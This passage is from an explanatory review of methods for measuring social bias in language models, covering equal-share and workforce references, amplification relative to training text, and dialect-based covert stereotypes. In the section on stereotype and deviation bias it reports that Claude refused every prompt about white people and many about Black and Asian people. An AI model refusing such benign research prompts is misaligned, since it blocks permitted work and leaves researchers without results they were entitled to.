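Their experiments measure accuracy rather than distance from such a distribution. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues hide the names of castes and religions in Indian news passages, ask a model to fill them in, and report the percentage it gets right as the bias score. A model scores 100 per cent if it correctly restores "Dalit" to a passage about job quotas and zero if it wrongly inserts "Muslim". Yet they also give a model's insertion of "Muslim" into a passage about national security as an example of harm.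 Their remedy is closer to the two-group definition. A small model proposes several next words, and a larger one picks the word whose probability changes least when part of the prompt changes, for instance from "violent" to "peaceful". The constitutional norm guides the larger model's training, but the formula for picking a word contains no reference distribution.

### Equal shares

The simplest reference gives every group the same share. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced a widely used set of tests called HELM, applies it to text that models generate. For a given job, the researchers take all the outputs that mention it and count the words from a list for each group, such as "she", "her" and "mother" for women. If C(i) is the count for group i and there are k groups, the score for the job is the total variation distance from equal shares:

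P_obs(i) = C(i) / Σ C(j)

stereotypical association = ½ Σ |P_obs(i) − 1/k|

The model's score is the average of the scores for a list of jobs. For "nurse" in the toy corpus, where 90 per cent of the pronouns are "she", the score is ½ × (|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.40. The score is 0.225 for "doctor" and 0.10 for "teacher", so the average is 0.242. The maximum score for two groups is 0.5.

HELM also applies the formula to all outputs together, whether or not they mention a job, and calls the result demographic representation. The toy model scores 0.10, the same as for "teacher", because "she" has a share of 0.4 in both cases. The formula allows references other than equal shares, and "teacher" would score zero if the reference were the overall shares of 0.4 and 0.6. *CLEVA* (2023), a set of tests for Chinese models, adopted both HELM scores.

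The HELM paper illustrates the method with four short texts. The three that mention a mathematician contain three male words and one female word, which gives a score of 0.25. But two of the male words, "his" and "he", refer to the same mathematician. Counting each mathematician once would give two men and one woman, and a score of 0.167. The paper warns that such counts can be brittle, partly because of the "male nurse" problem.

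HELM's word lists create further problems. The list of professions includes "nun", "businessman" and "dad", for which equal shares of male and female words would be a mistake. For race, the test uses surnames to recognise three groups: white, Hispanic and Asian. It has no list for Black people, so a model could get a perfect score without ever mentioning them. The list of white surnames includes "Williams" and "Jackson", which many Black Americans have.

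Equal shares also mean something different if the researcher supplies the pronouns. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked five models from the Llama family to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off. Their 300,000 prompts, in English, Spanish and German, varied the friend's pronoun and country of origin. They measured how far the suggestions in 22 job categories departed from equal shares. Since every pronoun appeared in the same number of prompts, a general shortage of "she" in the models' own writing could not affect the result. In this design the toy model would score zero for "teacher", as it does under the two-group definition.

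Llama3-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions, came closest to equal shares. Its mix of pronouns was nearly the same in every job category, although it suggested some categories much more often than others. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 further trained on Basque, spread its suggestions more evenly over the categories but almost never suggested some of them for "she". A researcher who uses equal shares therefore has to specify whether they are shares of people within each job or of jobs within the whole output. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that equal shares may be the wrong ideal, since a society may not need as many architects as teachers. They add that it might be best to ask about the friend's qualifications first.

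### The workforce as the reference

Another option is to compare the model with labour statistics. Suppose that women make up 85 per cent of nurses, 40 per cent of doctors and 75 per cent of teachers in the country where the toy corpus was written. (These figures are invented.)

| | nurse | doctor | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of "she" in the model | 0.90 | 0.275 | 0.40 |
| gap between "she" and "he" in the job's probability | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0 |
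| distance from equal shares | 0.40 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| share of women in the workforce | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| model minus workforce | +0.05 | −0.125 | −0.35 |

Measured against real-world shares, "teacher" is the most biased of the three words, although it is neutral under the two-group definition. "Nurse" is now the least biased, although it is the most biased under equal shares. No model could satisfy both standards, because their reference shares of "she" for nurses are 0.35 apart. Whatever share a model gives, its distances from the two references must add up to at least 0.35.

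The large gap for teachers partly reflects how rarely the corpus mentions women. If the workforce had as many people in each job as the corpus has sentences about it, it would be 62 per cent female, but only 40 per cent of the corpus's sentences use "she". A researcher could correct for this by weighting the model's probabilities of each job after "she" and "he" by the workforce's 62 and 38 per cent. The model's share of women would then be 0.62 for teachers, and the gap would shrink to −0.13. For doctors the share would be 0.48, so a shortage of women would become a surplus of 0.08. The same statistics can therefore give different results, depending on whether the model's general tendency to produce "he" more often than "she" counts as part of its bias about a job.

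### GPT-2 and American jobs

In *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), Kirk, Jun and colleagues used a weighting of this kind to compare the smallest version of GPT-2 with US labour statistics for 2019. GPT-2 is now obsolete, but it was then the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a" and "The Hispanic man works as a", and matched 44 of the 50 most common jobs to official categories.

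GPT-2's ranking of jobs by their share of women was close to the real one, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.628. It also made jobs look less segregated than they were. GPT-2's share of women was on average 8.7 percentage points too high in jobs where women held less than a quarter of the posts, and 6.5 points too low in jobs where they held more than three quarters. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may write more about exceptions, such as male nurses. Random errors could also explain some of the pattern, because an estimate for a job with 3 per cent women can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

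The results look worse in the other direction, from gender to job. The five most common jobs made up 41 per cent of GPT-2's completions for women, while the five most common real jobs employed 17 per cent of American women. For men the figures were 24 and 14 per cent. GPT-2 gave 11 per cent of women the job of nurse, compared with about 4 per cent in reality. The share of its nurses who were women could still be roughly right, because it produced too many nurses of both sexes. Kirk and colleagues therefore see the bias more in how few jobs GPT-2 gives women than in which jobs it gives them.

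Labour statistics are an imperfect reference even for someone who wants a model to match reality. The figures Kirk and colleagues used cover only the United States and only two genders. They also leave out informal work, so the researchers could not check how far GPT-2 exaggerated the number of women working as prostitutes.

### Stereotype bias and deviation bias

*Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) measures both differences between groups and differences from the real world. The researchers asked four assistants from 2024 to write a 200-word description of a person and then list the person's politics, religion, sexual orientation, class and job. Some prompts named a group, such as "a Hispanic man", and others gave only a first name, such as "Juan". Each gender had 500 descriptions based on names, and most other groups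 had 50.

Stereotype bias is the difference between groups. Wang and colleagues measure it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. They find the largest divergence between any two genders, any two ethnic groups and any two generations, and average the three. Deviation bias is the difference from US survey data. For each trait in each group, they test whether the model's percentage differs significantly from the real one, and the score is the share of tests that find a difference:

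deviation bias = number of significant differences / number of tests

These are the scores for prompts that named a group:

| model | politics, stereotype | politics, deviation | religion, stereotype | religion, deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.598 | 0.861 | 0.677 | 0.431 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.039 | 0.889 | 0.687 | 0.292 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.350 | 0.889 | 0.701 | 0.319 |
| Command R+ | 0.423 | 0.694 | 0.449 | 0.264 |

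GPT-4o mini's descriptions show why the two scores can disagree. The model described all the men, all the women and 82 per cent of the baby boomers as liberal, so its descriptions differed little between groups but greatly from the American population. On religion, the groups differed sharply, because it described every white, Black and Hispanic person as Christian and 98 per cent of Asian people as Buddhist.

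The lower deviation scores for religion are partly due to sample size. GPT-4o mini described no Hindus in its 500 descriptions based on male names or in its 50 based on ethnically neutral names. The survey share of Hindus was about 1 per cent in both cases, so the two results were equally far from it. But only the result for the 500 was statistically significant, because a random sample of 50 people from such a population would often include no Hindus. Deviation bias therefore measures the number of differences the researchers could detect rather than the size of those differences.

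The reference also has to describe the same people as the prompt. When the prompts gave typically white first names, the four models made 72 to 82 per cent of the people Jewish, far above the share among white Americans. But Wang and colleagues chose the names most distinctively white among babies born in New York City, which has a large Jewish population. The high percentages may be reasonable for names that are much more common among Jews.

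Some other deviations are too large for that explanation. With male names, GPT-4o mini made 93 per cent of the people gay or bisexual, while a Gallup survey puts the LGBTQ+ share of American adults at 7.6 per cent. The prompt may have contributed by listing "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual" as the options, since a model choosing among them at random would pick a minority orientation two thirds of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that listing options could have this kind of effect.

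Claude's scores in the table are hard to compare with the other models' scores because Claude refused every prompt about white people and roughly half of those about Black and Asian people. The study gives no deviation scores for occupations, on the grounds that real-world distributions are difficult to obtain.

### Whether a model should match an unequal world

Kirk and colleagues ask whether models should reflect existing inequalities or correct for them. The case for reflecting them is strongest when someone wants information. If a user asks what share of nurses are women, or uses a model to simulate a survey, equal shares would be wrong. Equal shares could also hide discrimination, for example by making half the surgeons women in a story about a hospital in 1950.

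One objection to using real-world shares as the standard is that they partly result from unfair treatment. Shah and colleagues cite computer science, where few people would call the present share of women ideal. Kirk and colleagues worry that a model that keeps linking women with a few jobs could influence employers' expectations, and note that jobs done mostly by women tend to pay less than similarly skilled jobs done by men. Wang and colleagues treat survey data as a description, not a target, and point out that an accurate distribution can coexist with harmful stereotypes.

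Matching the real shares also does not guarantee accurate text. A model that gave "she" a probability of 0.85 after "nurse" would match the invented workforce exactly, but under greedy decoding it would use "she" for every nurse. Some tests of accuracy do not limit differences between groups. Predictive parity, for example, requires a program's yes-or-no predictions to be equally reliable for each group. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) proves that a program can pass this test while giving one answer to almost everyone in one group and the opposite answer to almost everyone in the other.

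Knowing how a model will be used resolves much of the dispute over whether to measure bias against equal shares or the real world. Someone who wants a statistic needs the real share, and someone who wants career advice needs a model that doesn't change its answer with their gender. The dispute remains for open-ended writing, because a request for a story about a plumber doesn't determine how often the plumber should be a woman.

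For such cases, Shah and colleagues suggest agreeing on a direction instead of an exact distribution. This would work well for the toy model, whose share of "she" is too high for nurses and too low for doctors and teachers whether the reference is equal shares or the workforce. A developer could start correcting it without choosing between the two. The references conflict only when the model's share lies between them, as GPT-2's often did. In many jobs held mostly by men, GPT-2 mentioned women more often than their share of the workforce in labour statistics, but still less than half the time. Moving its shares closer to equal would have moved them further from the real workforce.

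## Bias measured against the training text

The training text can also serve as the reference distribution. By this standard the toy model has no bias, because its probabilities are the corpus frequencies, even though only 27.5 per cent of its doctors are "she". The comparison can help explain where a skew came from, but not whether it is fair. *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models* (Anoop K, Gangan and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation, which is that people wrote their historical prejudices into the text and models pass these on or even amplify them. If models only passed them on, a developer could predict a model's skew by counting words and remove it by editing the text.

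### Inheritance, amplification and reduction

For a given job, let t be the share of "she" in the training text and m the share in the model's output. The model has inherited the skew if m equals t. If m and t are on the same side of 0.5, the model has amplified the skew when m is further from 0.5 than t is, and reduced it when m is closer. For doctors in the toy corpus, t is 0.275, so an m of 0.1 would amplify the skew and an m of 0.4 would reduce it. An m of 0.8 would reverse the skew and also make it larger.

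Researchers have used at least three formulas to average bias over many jobs. The simplest is m − t, the change in women's share from the training text (t) to the model's output (m). Another is the change in the distance from equal shares, |m − 0.5| − |t − 0.5|. A third measures how much the share grows for whichever gender has the majority in the text.

Suppose one model has learned the toy corpus perfectly but uses greedy decoding, so it always uses "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors and teachers. A second model also always uses "she" for nurses, but raises the share of "she" by 0.3 for the other two jobs, to 0.575 for doctors and 0.7 for teachers.

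| average over the three jobs | greedy decoding | more women |
|---|---|---|
| change in the majority gender's share | +0.258 | −0.167 |
| change in distance from equal shares | +0.258 | +0.017 |
| change in women's share | −0.192 | +0.233 |

Greedy decoding amplifies the skew of every job, but women's share falls because two of the three jobs lean male. For the model with more women, the formulas give different results on whether the skew grew. Its teachers go from 60 per cent "he" to 70 per cent "she", which is a large reduction by the first formula and an amplification by the second.

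### Labels for photographs

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the formula based on the majority gender. They studied models that label photographs, not language models. For each photograph, one of their models names an activity and the person doing it. For an activity o and a gender g, they calculate

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

where c(o, g) is the number of photographs that show o with g, and the sum runs over both genders. Amplification is b in the model's labels minus b in the training labels, for whichever gender has more than half of the training photographs.

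Women were 67 per cent of the cooks in the training photographs and 84 per cent in the model's labels for new photographs. Amplification averaged 0.050, or five percentage points, across 212 activities, though only 46 per cent of the activities showed any. The average was higher, at 0.072, for activities where one gender appeared in more than 70 per cent of the training photographs. In a second collection, with 66 types of object, the average was 0.036.

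The cause is probably similar to greedy decoding. A model that must choose one label per photograph makes the fewest mistakes by choosing the more common gender whenever it can't tell. If two thirds of cooks are women, "woman" is the better guess for every cook whose photograph is too blurred to tell. Zhao and colleagues describe this effect in simple classifiers. A language model that draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities avoids it.

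Their remedy requires that, for each activity, the share of men across all the labels stay within 0.05 of the share in the training photographs. The program labels all the photographs, checks the shares, penalises the labels that pushed a share outside its limits, and repeats. On the test photographs, this lowered the average amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Because the target is the training share, removing all the amplification would still have left two thirds of the cooks female.

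### Prompts that differ from the text

Zhao and colleagues assume that the new photographs resemble the training ones. A similar assumption often fails for models that generate something from a prompt. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. They gave it prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" for 62 occupations and compared the share of women in its pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions named the occupation. They measured amplification as how much farther the generated share was from 50% than the training share. It averaged 12.57 percentage points, excluding occupations whose skew changed direction.

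About two thirds of this amplification disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated pictures with more suitable training pictures. The prompts never mentioned gender, but captions often do, especially when it is unexpected. Gender appeared in 68 per cent of the captions for female mechanics, against 30 per cent for male mechanics. Excluding captions that mentioned gender from the comparison lowered the amplification to 8.66 points. Also choosing the captions most similar to the prompts lowered it to 4.35.

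Their figures for engineers show how a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training data can appear to amplify bias. Women appear in 40 per cent of the pictures whose captions mention gender, 10 per cent of the others, and 25 per cent overall. The best possible predictor reproduces the frequencies for a given context. A prompt that doesn't mention gender resembles the captions that don't, so the predictor would draw women 10 per cent of the time. A researcher who compared this with the overall 25 per cent would report 15 percentage points of amplification.

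The "male nurse" problem creates the same difficulty for written text. Counting every sentence about nurses gives a different reference from counting only those that resemble the prompt.

### Removing documents

A match between text and model is only a correlation. To test whether the text causes the skew, a researcher can edit it and train the model again. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did this for word vectors. They define the differential bias of a document, or a set of documents, p as

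Δₚ B = B(w) − B(w̃)

where B is any bias score, w stands for the vectors learned from the whole corpus, and w̃ for the vectors learned without p.

Deleting 85 of the 90 "She is a nurse" sentences from the toy corpus would nearly close the gap for "nurse". P(nurse | she) would fall to 5/315, or 0.016, almost the same as after "he". But teachers would make up more of the remaining "she" sentences, so P(teacher | she) would rise from 0.5 to 0.635, and teaching would no longer be neutral between the pronouns. The total variation distance between the two job distributions would fall only from 0.208 to 0.135.

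The main experiment used 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. Retraining the vectors for every possible deletion would have taken too long, so Brunet and colleagues estimated each article's effect with influence functions, which use the slope and curvature of the training loss to predict how the vectors would change if a small part of the data were removed. To check the predictions, they removed whole sets of articles and retrained. Predicted and actual scores agreed closely, with an R² of at least 0.985 in every setting.

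Brunet and colleagues measured bias as the WEAT effect size for science and arts words with male and female terms, which was 1.14 on the full corpus. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to this score, or 0.07 per cent of the corpus, reversed its direction. They chose the articles using GloVe, but removing the top 10,000 also lowered the word2vec effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing 10,000 random articles from the GloVe corpus had no significant effect.

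For many of the influential articles, the effect on the score was easy to understand. Obituaries of male astronomers raised it, and an article about the obstacles facing women in astronomy lowered it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so second-order co-occurrence must have contributed to their effect. Counting the test words alone is therefore a poor way to find such documents. On a smaller Wikipedia corpus, removing ten documents chosen using influence functions lowered the effect size by 40 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for ten chosen by a count-based method.

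These experiments are the best evidence that text causes the bias in word vectors. However, so few articles could reverse the score partly because of a weakness in WEAT. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A few documents can change a rare word's vector a lot, and WEAT weights rare and common words equally. The result therefore does not show that 1,000 articles held most of the newspaper's gender bias.

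### Diseases in The Pile

Retraining a large language model on edited text is expensive, so researchers usually compare an existing model with its training text. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for gender and racial groups in The Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text. They then measured the probability that Pythia and Mamba, two model families trained only on The Pile, assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America", in ten wordings.

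For each disease, they ranked the groups once by their counts in the text and once by the model's scores. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. They also had official US rates for 15 of the diseases.

The models' rankings were usually closer to the text's rankings than to the real rates, with which they had almost no correlation. But they also differed considerably from the text. For gender, larger models agreed with the text less often on which group ranked first. For race, the text put Indigenous people second from last for 86 of the 89 diseases, while the models put Hispanic people there for nearly all of them. Agreement was no better for diseases that the text mentioned more often. These results do not support the claim in the paper's introduction that the models' scores align with the text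 regardless of size.

The text counts mix "white" as a race with "white" in "white blood cells", because Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to separate them. White people ranked first in these counts for 87 of the 89 diseases, and some of this must come from how common the word "white" is in general, just as "he" is more common than "she" among the toy corpus's teachers.

The comparison with real rates is also doubtful for race. The official figures count cases per 10,000 members of each group, but the test sentences concern which group most patients belong to. A small group can have the highest rate of a disease and still make up few of the patients, so a model could correctly rank white people first and still score poorly. This objection barely applies to gender, because the two groups in the official figures are about the same size and the correlation was still near zero.

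Chen and colleagues also tested post-trained models. None of the methods applied to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 brought its rankings closer to the real rates. All of them made the model favour women over men more often when the test sentences were in English.

A model's skew can depend on its design as well as its training text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models built on the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral designs, using a healthcare corpus of 89 billion tokens and two general collections as training text. In a test of how readily the models would prescribe opioids to patients from different groups, the patterns varied with both the design and the text, often unpredictably.

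### OLMo 7B and its training text

The Allen Institute for AI released the language model OLMo 7B with its training text, Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, used both to trace gender skew in occupations from the text to the base model and two post-trained versions. They sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the sentences in which the occupation appeared with male or female words.

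Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 per cent. Thaler and colleagues scored the skew with HELM's measure of stereotypical association. They describe the reference distribution as normal, which makes little sense for two categories, but their results use a uniform one, meaning equal shares. With two genders, an occupation's score is the distance between its female share and 0.5. The average for Dolma was 0.25, the score of an occupation split three to one.

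They then had the three models write about each occupation, using 23 prompts and four settings for sampling words, with 50 texts for each combination. This produced over 3 million texts, of which they kept only those whose gendered words were all male or all female. The SFT version was trained on examples of instructions and answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the Instruct version was also trained on preferences between answers.

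| | average association score | average change in women's share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B, base | 0.35 | −8.52 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.53 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.12 |

The right-hand column uses the simplest formula, m − t, whose sign alone doesn't show whether the model reduced the bias. Thaler and colleagues define a negative value as "de-amplification", but where the text already leans male, a lower share of women makes the skew worse. This happened in the base model, and its association score rose from 0.25 to 0.35. Elsewhere they describe the base model as amplifying the bias, which is correct on these figures.

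The association score has the opposite weakness, because it does not measure direction. Instruct scores 0.25, the same as the text, although its share of women is 27 points higher. Judging from the figures, women's share in architecture and engineering was about 19 per cent in the text, 12 per cent in the base model and 70 per cent in Instruct.

Across occupations, women's share in the base model's output correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, with all the prompts and settings tested. The correlation was moderate to low for the two tuned versions. As with the word-vector scores, a high correlation does not mean that the shares are equal. The base model appears to have learned Dolma's ordering of jobs by women's share, while mentioning women somewhat less often than Dolma does in most of them.

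It is less certain that training caused the 8.5-point drop. Dolma includes sentences that call a woman a "female pilot", while the prompts were neutral, such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". Seshadri and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch explained much of an even larger gap. Thaler and colleagues also counted sentences in Dolma but whole texts in the output, and discarded output texts that mentioned both genders.

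The increase after post-training is harder to trace to word counts. In the instruction data, 61 per cent of the gendered associations were male and 39 per cent female, which is more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, both the accepted and rejected answers leaned male, with an average imbalance of 12.8 per cent in the accepted answers and 20.4 per cent in the rejected ones. Preference training moves the model away from the rejected answers and towards the accepted ones, so it could have increased the share of women even though both leaned male, as Thaler and colleagues suggest.

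Some traditional differences between jobs remained. Instruct raised women's share by 52 points in life and social science, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair. Part of the overall increase may come from a change in prompts, because the base model had to continue unfinished sentences, while the tuned versions received requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a [occupation]".

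### OLMo 3 at four stages of training

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested a newer model, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, at four stages: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. At each stage, the model wrote stories about people in 15 occupations, 19,200 in all. Half of the stories came from prompts that gave the person's gender, and half from prompts that left the model to supply one.

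Another model identified the main character's gender in stories where the prompt had not stated it. On stories where the prompt had stated the gender, it was right 90.5 per cent of the time. Gadhia and colleagues then estimated how much each stage changed the odds that the character was a woman, compared with the base model. The right-hand column applies their estimates to a hypothetical occupation in which the base model made 25 per cent of the characters women.

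| stage | odds, relative to the base model | 95 per cent confidence interval | share of women, starting from 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 44% |
| preference training | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 48% |
| reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 51% |

The occupation mattered even more than the stage. Taking all stages together, the odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter. Multiplying very small odds by three changes little: if the base model made 1 per cent of carpenters women, the final model would make about 3 per cent women. (The statistical model assumes that each stage has the same multiplier for every occupation, so it can't show whether post-training affected some jobs more than others.)

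The fine-tuning data does not easily explain the increase in female characters. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7 per cent (2.41 million to 2.24 million), and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that neither figure explains the increase. The occupation mentions are the stronger evidence, since copying them should have pushed most jobs towards men. The 7.7 per cent surplus is less informative because it describes the balance of words in the data, while the odds ratios describe change relative to the base model.

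These results rule out the simplest version of the claim that models copy their skew from text, in which an overall count of words for each job predicts the model's output. Models could still copy it from a more specific part of the data. The prompts asked for short stories about imaginary workers, and the fine-tuning data could contain similar stories with mostly female characters, even if its other mentions of the same jobs lean male. Gadhia and colleagues also classified the occupation mentions using the users' side of each exchange. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the answers, so the balance in the answers would be a better guide.

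The comparison with the base model also involves a change of prompt, since the base model continued the opening of a story while the later versions followed an instruction. The prompts stayed the same after fine-tuning, so the rise from 2.31 to 3.14 avoids this problem. But that rise is much smaller, a factor of 1.36, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

The two OLMo base models also differed from each other. The OLMo 7B base model mentioned women less often than its training text did, whereas the OLMo 3 base model gave nearly all of 84 candidate occupations a higher share of women than US labour statistics do. The models had different training texts, and the OLMo 3 prompt explicitly invited the model to fill in a name and gender, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the models themselves.

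The ranking of jobs by their share of women seems to carry over most reliably from the training text. Post-training can raise the overall share of women in a model's output a good deal, but nurses remain more likely than engineers to be women, and engineers more likely than carpenters. A developer who saw only the overall rise might think the stereotypes had gone.

Post-training may also create differences that were absent before. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than those about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. After fine-tuning, they were less varied, by 0.50 standard deviations, because the stories about men had become much more varied and those about women only a little more. This reversal did not occur when the model chose the gender itself.

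## Bias when no group is named

Definitions that compare social groups usually use words such as "she", "Muslim" or "Juan" to identify which group a text is about, but many texts contain no such words. A defendant's statement or a job applicant's social media post may never mention the writer's race, but its grammar and vocabulary can still make one race more likely than another. A measure that swaps protected terms cannot detect differences in how a model responds to these texts, because they contain no terms to swap.

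In the toy corpus, a gap can persist even when a prompt contains no protected terms. Suppose each sentence also mentions whether the person knits, and in every job 80 per cent of the people called "she" knit, compared with 20 per cent of those called "he". A prompt can then mention knitting without a pronoun. Of the 440 people who knit, 74 are nurses, so P(nurse | knits) is 0.168. Of the 560 who don't, 26 are nurses, which gives 0.046. The log of the ratio is 1.29, about half the 2.60 for "she" and "he". If a developer retrained the model to give every job the same probability after either pronoun, but changed nothing else, the gap between the pronouns would disappear and the gap between knitters and non-knitters would remain.

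### Matched-guise probing

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts this technique to language models, comparing African American English with Standard American English. One of the tweets it uses begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard version has "I am" instead of "I be". The researchers put each version into prompts that never mention race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

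For n pairs of texts, with aᵢ in African American English and sᵢ in Standard American English, the association of a trait x with the dialect is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ)]

A positive score means the trait is more probable after African American English. For a single pair, the score is the same log ratio as the PMI difference between "she" and "he", with two dialects in place of the pronouns.

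Hofmann and colleagues had 2,019 pairs of this kind. Because real texts in different dialects also tend to differ in topic, they repeated the test with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. These tweets don't form pairs, so the formula adds up the probabilities before taking the ratio:

q(x) = log [Σ P(x | aᵢ) / Σ P(x | sᵢ)]

A score's sign means the same thing in both formulas, but its size may not. If the probability of "lazy" rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 in one pair of texts and stays at 0.1 in another, the paired formula gives 1.15. The unpaired formula gives 0.009, because the tenfold rise hardly affects the total. The main results average the two kinds of score.

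### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The experiments covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are now several generations old, so the figures are for models from 2024 and earlier. The traits came from a series of studies, from 1933 to 2012, in which Americans chose five adjectives to describe an ethnic group.

| | five strongest associations |
|---|---|
| Americans on African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
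| Americans on African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, when the prompt names Black people | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, when the prompt contains the dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues call a model's associations with a named group overt stereotypes and its associations with the dialect covert stereotypes. GPT-3.5's list of overt stereotypes began with "brilliant", while its covert list began with "lazy". Across the models, the covert stereotypes most closely resembled those of 1933.

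The paper concludes that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any human stereotypes recorded in experiments. The comparison is uneven because the people gave opinions about a named group, while the models' adjectives are those whose probability rose most when the text changed from one dialect to the other. People's judgements of speakers they had only heard would be a closer match.

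A ranking also doesn't show how large the associations are. Hofmann and colleagues measure their size by subtracting the average score of the other adjectives from that of the 1933 stereotypes. For GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the difference on the paired tweets was 0.097, so the dialect made a typical stereotyped adjective about 10 per cent more probable relative to the others.

To study employment, the researchers replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so the models were, on average, slightly less likely to link speakers of the dialect with these jobs. The jobs with the weakest links included psychologist, professor and economist, and the strongest included cook, soldier and guard. An increase of 0.1 in a job's association with the dialect was associated with a drop of 0.78 points on a nine-point prestige scale, and the association accounted for about a fifth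 of the variation in prestige. This result comes from the older models. GPT-3.5 showed no significant relationship, and the researchers could not test GPT-4 because of OpenAI's restrictions.

In the criminal cases, the only evidence was a tweet, which the prompt presented as the defendant's statement. The models had to choose between "acquitted" and "convicted" for an unspecified crime, and between "life" and "death" for a murder.

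| | convicted, African American English | convicted, Standard American English | death, African American English | death, Standard American English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The conviction figures leave out T5, whose vocabulary lacks the two words. Contrary to the trend, the smallest RoBERTa and the second-smallest T5 assigned the death penalty less often to speakers of the dialect. Before counting a verdict, the researchers corrected for how probable each word was without any statement. The percentages therefore measure the effect of the statement, not how often a model would sentence someone to death if a user asked for a verdict.

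### What else a dialect conveys

A dialect can also suggest where someone grew up, how much schooling they had and how formally they are writing, so a model that responds to dialect may be responding to these cues rather than to race. Topic explains part of the results, since the gap in death sentences was 8.5 percentage points for unrelated tweets but 3.0 for tweets with the same meaning. It can't explain all of them, because the gap in convictions was larger for tweets with the same meaning (8.5 points) than for unrelated tweets (2.7 points).

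The supplement to the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tests whether the models instead associate bad traits with any dialect, or with any departure from standard English. It compares stories in three dialects, then compares the original tweets with standard English tweets with random errors added.

| text | strength of the 1933 stereotypes |
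|---|---|
| stories in African American English | 0.029 |
| the same stories in Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| the same stories in Indian English | 0.006 |
| tweets in African American English | 0.097 |
| standard tweets with random errors | 0.048 |

The tweets with errors were much harder for the models to predict than the tweets in dialect, yet they evoked the stereotypes only half as strongly. Tests of single features gave similar results. "Finna", a marker of the immediate future in African American English, scored 0.070, while the related Southern phrase "fixin to" scored 0.033. The invented error "he am going" had no significant effect.

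These controls are good evidence that the results don't come from a general bias against dialects or mistakes, at least in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. Hofmann and colleagues did not run them on GPT-4, which showed one of the sharpest contrasts between overt and covert stereotypes. RoBERTa's score for Indian English (0.046) was also close to its score for African American English (0.053). No control isolates formality. Writing "chattin" for "chatting" scored 0.049, and people of every background drop the final "g" in casual messages.

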